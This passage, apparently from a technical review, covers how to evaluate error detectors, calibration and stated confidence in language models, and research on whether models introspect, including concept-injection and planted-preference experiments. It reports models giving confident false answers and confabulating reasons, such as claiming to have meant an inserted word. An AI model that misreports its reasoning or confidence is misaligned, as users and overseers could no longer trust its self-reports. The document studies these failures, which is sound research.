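Most tests put all errors together and report one AUROC. The pooled figure is an average of the figures for each kind of error, weighted by how common the kinds are. AUROC compares a random correct answer with a random error, which is recall-driven with a probability equal to the recall-driven share of errors, $w$. For any fixed score, therefore,

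$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = w \cdot \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{recall}} + (1-w)\cdot \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{unanchored}}$$

When the detector is the probability of LLaMA's answers, $w$ is 0.16, so the pooled score is $0.16 \times 0.49 + 0.84 \times 0.86$, or about 0.80. This detector is no better than chance for one error in six, even though its pooled score looks fairly good. A detector that scored 0.80 on both kinds of error would have the same pooled score and be much more useful for questions about famous people.

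A test that avoids this problem could run as follows:

1. Collect answers in the subject and question format that matter, and check them against a reliable source.
2. Sort the errors by cause before testing any detector. With access to the model, block attention from the subject and measure the change, and try more than one dividing line. Without access, divide the questions by how well known their subjects are. This is only a rough substitute, since even among the best known people most of LLaMA's errors were unanchored.
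3. Compare each kind of error with the correct answers, and report its AUROC, its share of all errors and a confidence interval.
4. Ask the model whether it accepts each answer, and report separately how the detector does on right answers that the model rejects and wrong ones that it accepts.
5. Repeat the test after any further training, because training can change the mix of errors.

The refusal experiment shows why the last step matters. If LLaMA, trained to refuse as described, refused at the same rates across all 12,293 questions, it would still make about 1,330 unanchored errors and 1,010 recall-driven ones. Total errors would fall by nearly three quarters, but the recall-driven share would rise from 16 to 43 per cent. If the answer's probability still separated each kind of error from correct answers as well as before, its pooled AUROC would drop from 0.80 to 0.70. Someone who saw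 only the pooled figures would think the detector had become worse, when the training had removed most of the errors the detector was good at finding.

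## Checking whether confidence follows the ground

Most people who use a language model can't record its hidden states or sort its errors by cause, so they can only ask it how sure it is. Suppose it answers that Obama was born in Chicago and puts its confidence at 90 per cent. That number may vary with whether the answer is true, how strongly the model recalls it, how familiar the topic is, or how the question is worded. These tend to go together, since a model has read more about famous people, recalls more about them and is more often right. So even if a model's confident answers are usually right, its confidence may follow something other than the truth.

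### Separating the four influences

A tester can vary one influence at a time and hold the others as steady as possible.

| Influence | What to vary | What to hold steady |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | "Obama taught law in Chicago" and "Obama was born in Chicago" | Person, city, phrasing and, as far as possible, strength of recall |
| Strength of recall | Two false birthplaces, one that the model strongly favours and one that it hardly considers | Person and phrasing; both answers are false |
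| Familiarity | A famous person and an obscure one | Phrasing; both answers are true, and the model gives them the same probability |
| Wording | "How sure are you, in per cent?" and "Rate your confidence from 0 to 9" | Question and answer |

If confidence stays about the same across many pairs of questions that differ in one influence, then confidence doesn't depend on that influence. A single pair is weak evidence, because two questions never match exactly in every other respect.

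Without such a test, we can easily mistake familiarity for truth. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, a person's popularity predicted unanchored errors well but did not help predict recall-driven ones. A model whose confidence depended only on fame would therefore seem well informed until it made a mistake about someone famous.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) came close to varying only whether an answer was true. Their models answered a factual question and then rated their confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the true one, changed no other words, and had the model rate it again. Confidence sometimes rose, sometimes barely changed, and sometimes fell sharply. Where it fell, the model was more confident in its own false answer than in the true one, which suggests that its confidence followed how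 strongly it recalled an answer.

The swap changes the answer's source as well as its truth. The model produced the false answer and the researchers supplied the true one, so confidence might fall after any replacement. Substituting a second false answer would test this. If confidence fell just as far, we could not infer anything from the drop about how the model treats true answers.

The effect of wording is easier to control. In one version of Lu's multiple-choice test, models judged an answer by replying X for correct and Y for incorrect. He then swapped the letters and averaged the two results, so that a preference for one letter would cancel out.

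Asking a model to rate its state can also change the state being measured. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight open models rate their own happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9 during conversations, and compared the ratings with probes trained to detect those states. In the cases where rating and probe were clearly related, a probe reading taken before the question explained on average 2 per cent of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6 per cent for one taken after it. The question shifted the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a neutral question about the length of the last reply shifted them just as much. The ratings were therefore a poor guide to the model's state before the question. Confidence may behave differently, but this result is a reason to check.

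### A hundred answers at 70 per cent

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, states 70 per cent confidence every time, and gets 70 right. Its calibration is perfect. To find its AUROC, we compare each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs. Confidence is tied in all of them, and a tie counts as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2100}{2100} = 0.5$$

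A second model also gets 70 out of 100 right. It states 90 per cent confidence for 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 50 per cent for the other 50, of which 25 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated. But when each right answer is paired with each wrong one, the right answer has the higher confidence in $45 \times 25 = 1{,}125$ of the 2,100 pairs, and the two are tied in $45 \times 5 + 25 \times 25 = 850$. Ties count as half, so the model's AUROC is $(1125 + 425)/2100$, or about 0.74.

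From the first model's 70 per cent, a user can expect about 30 errors in 100 answers. They can use this to decide whether the answers are worth having, or how much time to allow for checking, but not to choose which answers to check. If they have time to check 30 of the first model's answers, they will find 9 errors on average. With the second model, they can pick all 30 from the answers at 50 per cent and find 15. The first model's calibration also depends on the mix of questions. If the questions get harder and only half its answers are right, the model will no longer be calibrated if it keeps stating 70 per cent.

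Researchers usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $n$ answers are in group $b$, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. Both models above have an ECE of zero, so ECE can't distinguish them.

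This limitation matters for attempts to repair overconfidence. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Zhao and colleagues measured ECEs between 0.49 and 0.65 for three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They located the parts of each model that most raised its stated confidence. When they replaced the output of the top ten parts in Llama-3.2-3B with a fixed average while it rated its answers, the model's ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.018.

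That is nearly perfect calibration, but it doesn't require the model's confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones very well. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), fell from 0.495 to 0.161. If a fifth of the model's answers were right, it could match this score by stating 20 per cent every time, since $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. A gentler intervention, which shifted the same parts without overwriting them, gave a higher ECE, 0.063, but a lower Brier score, 0.146. Because the Brier score rewards separation as well as calibration, the gentler version probably separated right answers from wrong ones better.

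### How a model arrives at its number

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, published by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, is often the starting point for research on whether models can assess their own answers. It is a main source for the finding that token probabilities are well calibrated when a model chooses among fixed options or between yes and no. Further training can make them less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts that OpenAI published in 2023, in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. The confidence a model states as a number is different from a token probability, and until recently little was known about where that number comes from.

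*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traces how a model computes the confidence it states, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, where the researchers work. The model answered trivia questions and then chose one of several confidence levels. It might have worked out its confidence only when asked, or formed an assessment while answering and retrieved it later.

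To decide between these, the researchers looked at the line break directly after the answer. A model processes text from left to right, so nothing at that point can depend on a request for confidence that comes afterwards. They ran several experiments on it:

- They pushed the hidden state at the line break towards high or low confidence, and the stated confidence rose or fell accordingly. The same push one token later had no effect.
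- They copied the hidden state at the line break from a low-confidence answer into a run with a high-confidence one. Stated confidence fell, although the question and the answer were the same as before. Copying from another high-confidence answer didn't have this effect.
- They prevented the position where the model states its confidence from drawing on the question and the answer directly. This changed about 10 per cent of the ratings, no more than in a control condition. With a short prompt, cutting it off from the line break changed about 21 per cent.

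The model therefore seems to assess its answer as it finishes writing, then retrieve that assessment when asked how confident it is. This gives stated confidence an advantage over the ratings in Martorell and Bianchi's study, because at least part of its basis exists before the model is asked.

The assessment is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10 per cent of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38 per cent. Intervening at the point where the model chooses the first token of its answer didn't affect confidence. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

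Stated confidence draws on something besides token probability, but the extra information isn't necessarily about whether the answer is correct. The 38 per cent is a share of the variation in confidence, not in correctness. Stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.71, slightly worse than the 0.75 for average token probability. Lu's results also suggest that a model's assessment can separate answers it accepts from answers it rejects while being wrong about many of them.

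Gemma's ECE in this experiment was 0.12, far better than the smaller models' figures on PopQA, though the questions were different. With the short prompt and a scale from 0 to 9, its ECE was 0.17 and its AUROC 0.68, so the form of the question made a modest difference. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that smaller models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state close to the maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. Their stated confidence is near chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, while probes of their hidden states reach an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions. All these are open models of modest size, so the results don't show how well the largest commercial models would do.

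### Errors that a model makes every time

Token probability, agreement between samples and a model's stated confidence score each detect some errors. They are least useful for errors the model makes consistently, such as giving the same false birthplace every time someone asks.

Token probability comes from the same calculation that selects the answer. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) points out that under greedy decoding the chosen token has the highest probability by definition, so this measure can never favour a different answer. A low probability, such as 0.04 for "Portland", is still a useful warning. But if a strong association gives the wrong answer "Chicago" a probability of 0.95, that figure is indistinguishable from the probability of a well-remembered fact.

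Sampling several answers to the same question shows that a model is guessing when the guesses differ. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since he was born in autumn.

Repeated sampling measures how much a model's answers vary, so agreement among them is misleading when the model's errors hardly vary. When DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. If a model gives Chicago a probability of 0.95 as Obama's birthplace, five samples will all name Chicago 77 per cent of the time ($0.95^5$), as often as they would all name a correct answer with the same probability.

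A stated confidence number is more promising because the model's assessment of an answer is partly separate from its choice of that answer. In principle, it could give an answer and then rate it as doubtful. But this helps only if whatever caused the error doesn't also distort the assessment, and a strong association may lead the model both to give a wrong answer and to rate it highly. This pattern fits the cases in which Zhao and colleagues' models preferred their own false answers to the true ones. To catch such an error, a user needs information from outside the model, such as a birth record.

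### How grading shapes the report

A model may also have usable information about its uncertainty and no incentive to act on it. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average and abstaining scores none, so even a wild guess is worth making. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth gave partial credit for admitting ignorance, though possibly less than for an answer containing errors. Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better on average than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

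They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then beats abstaining if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. The model does best if it answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

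For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but by their formula a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) A model with a 90 per cent chance of being right gains $0.9 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.6$ points on average by answering. At 75 per cent it breaks even, and at 60 per cent it loses 0.6 points.

This rule rewards separation. Right-or-wrong grading does not, so it gives both models with 70 right answers out of 100 a score of 70. With a threshold of 0.75, the model that always states 70 per cent confidence would score $70 - 30 \times 3 = -20$ if it answered everything, so it should abstain on every question and score 0. The other model can answer the 50 questions on which it is 90 per cent confident and abstain on the rest, for a score of $45 - 5 \times 3 = 30$.

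Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and abstains otherwise. A tester can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates at several thresholds, without asking the model for a numerical confidence. But the model that is always 70 per cent sure can pass by answering everything at a threshold of 0.5 and nothing at 0.75. As with ECE, the tester therefore also needs to measure how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

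Better grading also can't supply information a model lacks. If nothing in the model distinguishes its false belief about Obama's birthplace from its true beliefs, it will answer "Chicago" at a threshold of 0.75 and lose 3 points. Repeated losses might teach it to be more cautious about birthplaces in general, but it would then abstain on some it would have answered correctly.

### The same answer at two levels of confidence

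A number can also carry information that the statement next to it lacks. Ferrara (August 2026) found an example in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* while testing whether models can tell that somebody has altered their computation. He tested eight open models from seven families, with about 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, on questions from twelve standard tests.

In intervention trials, software altered the model's hidden states at layer 16, while in sham trials it altered nothing. In both, the model then had to report whether its computation had changed and how confident it was. Without the sham trials, a model that always reported a change would seem to detect every intervention. Ferrara also tried random alterations, and in one model he matched them to the real ones in how much they disturbed its output. As a further check, he gave the same questions to an unaltered copy of the model that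 saw only the visible text.

None of the eight models could distinguish intervention from sham. For the two most-tested models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the AUROC over 11,216 pairs of trials was 0.5007, and a statistical test put any advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. In the smaller test of all eight models, Qwen always reported no change. Mistral reported a change in 95 per cent of intervention trials and 90 per cent of sham trials, counting only the replies that the software could read.

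The main analysis leaves out unreadable replies, which were more common after interventions. When Ferrara counted them as no evidence of a change, the tiny positive effect became negative. He therefore doesn't treat 0.5007 as a sign of detection, and neither method of counting shows any useful ability to detect changes.

Probes at layer 16 distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with 96 per cent accuracy in Qwen and 75 per cent in Mistral. In the later layers he tested, the probes made no errors on the 48 runs held back for testing. He also trained a version of Qwen to report such alterations, and it correctly classified 100 intervention trials and 100 sham trials, with alterations not used in its training. So the models' hidden states contain enough information to detect the alterations, and the test can register detection when it occurs.

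In the ordinary version of Qwen, the confidence figure reflected some of this information. In all 94 intervention trials and all 96 sham trials with a readable reply, the model said that nothing had changed, so its answer could not distinguish the two (AUROC of exactly 0.5). But its mean confidence in that answer was 0.620 after an intervention and 0.858 after a sham. As a detector of interventions, low confidence had an AUROC of 0.647 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.572 to 0.723).

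The number may have varied while the statement stayed the same because the models always chose the most probable token. The probability of "yes, something changed" could have risen from 5 to 40 per cent without altering the reply. A scale with many values can reveal such a shift, so a tester who reads only the words may miss information that the model outputs.

The signal is weak, though, since 0.647 is much closer to guessing than to perfect separation. The two averages can differ this much even with a weak signal, for example if confidence fell almost to zero in three out of ten altered runs and stayed the same in the other seven. A user who sees a confidence of 0.62 also can't tell whether it is low for that model without knowing the model's stated confidence in unaltered runs.

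The evidence for the signal is also fairly weak. It comes from one model, whose result was one of the two largest of the eight, and Ferrara didn't correct for selecting it. The other large result, from GLM-4-9B, was barely above chance at 0.571 (0.503 to 0.638). The design used only two questions from each of the twelve tests, so the 96 sham trials cover 24 questions with four runs each. The first model's interval treats every reply as independent. If the four runs of a question were nearly identical, the interval would be about twice as wide and its lower end would be roughly 0.5.

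Even a strong signal wouldn't show that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in ordinary use, because Qwen was rating its claim that nothing had changed, not its answer to the test question, and the interventions came from outside. It also wouldn't show that the model had detected a change. The altered hidden states feed into the calculation that produces the confidence rating, so they may have lowered it directly. Ferrara calls this first-order leakage, and distinguishes it from a case in which one part of the computation uses the state of another, so that the report represents the change. His experiment can't show which of the two lowered Qwen's confidence.

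## Testing whether a report comes from what it describes

Suppose the model from the opening example says, "I answered 'Chicago' because Obama's name often appears near that city in my training texts." It may be right. But those texts also include articles about how language models go wrong, and the model could have taken its explanation from one of them. It would then explain any answer this way, including answers it reached differently. When such a report is right, it is faithful but not grounded, because the process it describes didn't produce it.

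To test a model's explanation of its answer, a tester has to know, or be able to change, what the answer is based on, without relying on what the model says about it. Asking "Is that really why?" only gets another self-report, and whatever produced the first explanation can also produce a "yes".

### Rival definitions of introspection

Researchers disagree about what such a test should look for. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan proposed in 2025 that a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. This definition excludes an explanation copied from an article, but it includes some reports that seem no more introspective. Suppose somebody secretly activates the concept of boats inside a model, and it mentions boats in three replies. If it then reports, based on those replies, that it is preoccupied with boats, its internal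 state has caused an accurate report. Siyuan Song and colleagues object that anybody reading the conversation could have reached the same conclusion. They call a process introspective only if it gives more reliable information about the model's states than an outsider without special knowledge could get with the same amount of computation.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, discusses both proposals and sets four conditions of his own:

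1. Accuracy: the description is true of the internal state.
2. Grounding: if the state had been different, the description would have changed accordingly.
3. Internality: the state doesn't affect the description by way of text the model has already written.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state, and doesn't just put the state into words.

The third condition excludes the model that reads its own remarks about boats. The fourth excludes a model that completes "I am thinking about" with "love" because somebody has stimulated the neurons that make it say that word. The sentence is true and the stimulation caused it, but the model didn't recognise anything about itself before it produced the word. Lindsey accepts that his experiments give only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

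In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) require only that a report be faithful and grounded. They look for a common cause of the report and the behaviour it describes. On this approach, a choice needn't cause the report about it, since one stored preference can produce both.

A causal link between a model's state and its report is weak evidence if it isn't specific to that state. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed models' hidden states towards or away from happiness, interest, focus or impulsivity, the matching rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was more closely related to the probe for its own state than to the other three probes in only 9 of the 32. The ratings depended on the models' states but didn't clearly show which one.

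A change can also affect a report without going through the state it describes. Suppose training makes a model choose risky bets and separately makes it more likely to say "I like risk". The report is accurate, but the training caused it directly rather than through the model's liking for risk. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call this problem causal bypassing.

### Planting a state

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, planted states whose content he knew. For each of 50 randomly chosen words, he recorded a model's hidden state just before its reply to "Tell me about" that word, and subtracted the average for other words. This gave him a vector for the concept $c$, which he could add to the hidden states in a later conversation:

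$$v_c = h(c) - \bar h, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v_c$$

Here $h(c)$ is the recorded state, $\bar h$ is the average and $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection. In the later prompt, the experimenters told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued through the reply. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, report an injected thought and name the right concept. It also had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, since a model that has just written "bread" for no apparent reason could infer the injection from its own text.

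Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. It never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one, though its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Weak injections often went unreported, and strong ones took over the replies. With "ocean" injected, the model once denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When the prompt didn't mention injections and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed one. The successful replies also included descriptions of how the injection felt, which Lindsey thinks the model may have made up.

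Another of his experiments examined a model's claims about where its words came from. He showed the model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and then wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, Opus 4.1 typically called it an accident. If he injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, it was more likely to accept the word as intended and invent a reason for it. Injecting a different concept, or injecting the concept of bread after the reply, did not have this effect.

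So the claim "I meant to say that" depends on the model's hidden states from before it replied. But the claim was false, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention. A report can depend on the right kind of state and still be wrong if someone else put that state there.

### Does the model say yes to anything?

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Godet found something like this in Mistral-22B, where injections pushed the model towards "yes" about as much when it was asked whether 1 + 1 = 3 as when it was asked about injections. Lindsey checked for this by asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", and injections didn't make it answer "yes" more often. He also tried a prompt that invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it had detected nothing, so it could mention the injected concept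 without claiming to detect an injection. The model still detected injections in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a choice of position. They gave three open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten labelled tokens. They injected a concept at one token or at none, and the model had to give the label of the injected token, or "none" if there was no injection. The researchers read the answer from the scores for the first output token, so the model had no text of its own to learn from. Averaged over six sets of labels, the models picked the right position in 44 to 66 per cent of the injection trials, a result that a general push towards "yes" can't produce. Guessing among the ten positions would give 10 per cent.

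The models correctly answered "none" in 63 to 89 per cent of trials without an injection, but their accuracy depended heavily on the labels. When the digit labels were shuffled, LLaMA-3.1-8B was right in only 4 of 30 such trials. The researchers had also kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best, so the figures describe favourable cases. This may be one reason these models did so much better than Ferrara's, which couldn't tell an altered run from an unaltered one.

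*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects injections. The researchers used a separate program to break the feed-forward networks' activity into features, which are patterns that tend to occur together. Soon after an injection, a very large number of features each respond weakly. These "evidence carriers" suppress a smaller set of "gates", which otherwise promote the answer "no". When the researchers reset the gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent.

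The same change had less effect on naming the concept. When the researchers began the model's reply with a claim to have detected something, the model still named the right concept in 46 per cent of trials, down from 58 per cent. Detecting something and naming it therefore seem to rely on largely different mechanisms.

Macar and colleagues give another argument against the idea that injections simply push the model towards answering "yes". If one direction in the hidden states were responsible, an injection and its exact opposite couldn't both trigger detection. They subtracted one concept vector from another and injected both the difference and its opposite. Both versions triggered detection 23 per cent of the time for pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, and 3 per cent of the time for pairs that it usually missed.

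Training strongly affected what the models reported. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, another open model, accurate detection first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's hidden states that makes it refuse requests, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 11 to 64 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7 per cent. So a model may report noticing nothing because training has made it less likely to claim to have inner states.

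Zou and colleagues found a similar division among attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. A group of 32 heads influenced whether a model reported a position at all, and one or two later heads influenced which position it reported. The researchers combined the first group's outputs from an injection at one token with the later heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models then reported the injection position used for the later heads in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the one used for the first group in only 3 to 5 per cent. Macar and colleagues had found that attention contributed little to detection. The results may differ because only Zou's task required a model to carry information about a position from one place in the text to another.

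### Does it notice a change in itself, or just something odd?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that models may detect injections only as they would detect anything unusual. They added trials that left the hidden states unchanged but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with a certain concept. When the only options were an injected thought or no intervention, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in some of these trials too. When the researchers added "manipulated text" as a third option, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. Qwen2.5-72B couldn't either, but it had rarely reported injections even before the third option was added.

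The models in this experiment may have had grounds for reporting that something was odd, but not for saying that somebody had changed their hidden states. Similarly, a driver who feels a vibration but can't tell whether it comes from the engine or the road has grounds for saying that something is shaking, but he would be guessing if he said that the engine was failing.

The objection doesn't undermine the finding that models can locate an injection, because the text was the same wherever Zou and colleagues injected the concept. They also wrote the concept's name at one of the ten positions without injecting anything, and the models rarely pointed to it, so they don't react to every unexpected word. But a stray word in a list is less strange than a prompt that describes an obsession, and the models never had to choose between altered text and altered hidden states. It is also unknown whether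 Opus 4.1 could tell the two apart, since researchers outside Anthropic can't alter its hidden states.

Singh and colleagues also think that introspection in the strong sense requires a second-order process, whose input represents another computation in the same system. A model uses its own hidden states when it judges that a review is hostile, but nobody calls that introspection. They argue that detecting an injection may be no different, and that the circuit Macar and colleagues found could be an ordinary anomaly detector. Zou and colleagues reply that such a detector counts as introspective access if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into words.

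This dispute is largely about what "introspection" means. An anomaly detector is enough to ground a report that something is unusual, but not to show that a model can report why it gave a particular answer, which is what most users want to know.

### Planting a reason

Injected concepts come from outside the model, but its reasons for choosing one thing over another usually come from its training. In 2025, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for the features of each option. The models could then state those weights accurately without having seen their own choices, and further training improved their reports. Atkinson and colleagues used the same design with open models, so they could also examine the models' internal workings.

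Their main model, Qwen3-32B, learned to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had five hidden weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the product. The correct choice was the option $x$ with the higher score:

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \, \frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$, $x_i$ is its value, and the fraction shows where that value lies between the lowest and highest possible. If only price and noise mattered to Gregor, with weights of −100 and 40, a machine 20 per cent of the way up the price range and 50 per cent of the way up the noise range would score $-20 + 20 = 0$. One at 50 and 90 per cent would score $-50 + 36 = -14$, so he would buy the first. Gregor likes noise here, which nobody would guess. Because the weights were random, a model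 couldn't report them correctly by relying on common sense.

The training examples showed the options and the right choice, but never the weights. The researchers then gave the model two tasks in separate conversations. In one, the model made choices, and the researchers used these to estimate the weights it was actually using, $\hat p$. In the other, it reported how heavily it had weighed each attribute, $\tilde p$. They measured how well the model had learned the task by the correlation between $\hat p$ and the target weights, $p$, and how faithful its reports were by the correlation between $\hat p$ and $\tilde p$.

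After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices correlated with the target weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report. So early in training, the model had a consistent reason for its choices that it could state only later.

The faithfulness of reports also depended on model size. Versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose nearly as well as the largest version, but their reports tended to describe the reverse of what they did. Atkinson and colleagues can't explain this. In Gemma 4, strong faithfulness appeared only in the version with 31 billion parameters, where it rose with performance instead of lagging behind.

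### Where the preference is stored

The proposed explanation is that a model can report a preference only if the preference is represented early enough in the network for the existing mechanisms that produce language to use it. The researchers had trained only an adapter, a small set of weights added to each layer, and left the original model unchanged. They removed the adapter one layer at a time and observed when the choices and reports broke down. This happened 5 to 6 layers earlier in the faithful model than in the unfaithful one, so the preferences had apparently moved towards the input.

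They also tried to force the preferences into particular layers. When they trained all 40 layers of a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, it didn't report faithfully. Its reports became markedly more faithful when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Training only later layers didn't help, so the improvement didn't come simply from training fewer weights.

This would explain why a model can act on a preference that it can't describe. If training stores the preference in a late layer, the preference can still influence the choice between A and B, but it comes too late for the process that turns preferences into reported numbers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues address the more general question of which representations a model can put into words. A workspace here is a store of information that many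 processes can use. A preference outside it might guide choices without being reportable. Atkinson's results fit this idea, but they locate preferences by layer and don't show whether reportable ones enter such a workspace.

### A test that ignores the report's content

Atkinson and colleagues then asked whether they could recognise a faithful model without checking its reports. They froze the models from steps 1,000 and 3,000 and trained another small adapter on each for a new character, using the same data. Adapters trained on the earlier model usually produced unfaithful reports, while those trained on the later model produced faithful ones. The researchers kept 32 pairs in which both adapters chose well, with a correlation of at least 0.9, but faithfulness was below 0.3 in one and above 0.9 in the other.

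For each adapter, they scored how much every part contributed to the choice and, separately, to the report. This gave two long vectors, $a_{\text{choice}}$ and $a_{\text{report}}$, which they compared by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{attribution similarity} = \frac{a_{\text{choice}} \cdot a_{\text{report}}}{\lVert a_{\text{choice}} \rVert \, \lVert a_{\text{report}} \rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 if both tasks depend on the same parts in the same proportions, and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, a difference of 0.26 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). In the faithful models, the most important layer for both tasks was layer 38. In the unfaithful models, it was layer 38 for reports but layer 49 for choices.

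These scores only approximate causal effects, so the researchers also intervened directly. They kept the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and tested the adapter on the other task. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of their full effect. This is the study's best evidence that choices and reports have a common cause, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the report.

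The two groups overlap, however, with standard deviations of 0.26 for the faithful models and 0.10 for the unfaithful ones. If both were normally distributed, similarity would separate a faithful model from an unfaithful one with an AUROC of about 0.82. Atkinson and colleagues say their method distinguishes groups, not individual models. In their view, high similarity is good evidence that a model is faithful, but low similarity is only weak evidence that it isn't. A faithful model with low similarity might be what they call a correct confabulator, whose reports are accurate but come from something other than the preference.

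All the faithful adapters were on the later model and all the unfaithful ones on the earlier model, so the longer training of the underlying model could account for some of the difference. To look for the same relationship within the earlier model, the researchers compared the characters it described well with those it described badly. Similarity and faithfulness were still related, but weakly (correlation 0.20, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.38).

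The preferences were also unusually simple. Each was a weighted sum of five attributes, and a reason for answering a factual question may not reduce to a formula like that. When the researchers let Qwen3-32B reason before it replied, its reports stayed comparatively faithful throughout training. The model may have worked out the attribute weights by trying out choices in writing, which Lindsey's internality condition would exclude.

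### Comparing the model with an outsider

If a model has special access to itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Felix Binder and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same task did, which Binder and colleagues took as evidence of special access. In 2025, Song and colleagues tested what models report about their own knowledge of language and concluded that models had no such access.

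Both results can hold because the two groups compared a model's success with different baselines. Suppose other models predict model A more accurately the more they resemble it. A model with a similarity of 0.5 is right 60 per cent of the time, and one with a similarity of 0.7 is right 64 per cent. A straight line through these points predicts 70 per cent for a similarity of 1, which only A itself has. If A predicts itself with 70 per cent accuracy, it beats every other model, as Binder and colleagues found, but it does no better than its similarity predicts, as Song and colleagues found.

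Lindsey interprets the dispute in much the same way. Models predict themselves better than other models predict them because each has its own learned concepts, but this doesn't show that they observe their own processing. Their predictions could still be grounded. For example, the same association could lead a model both to say "Chicago" and to predict that it will, even if nothing in the model monitors that association.

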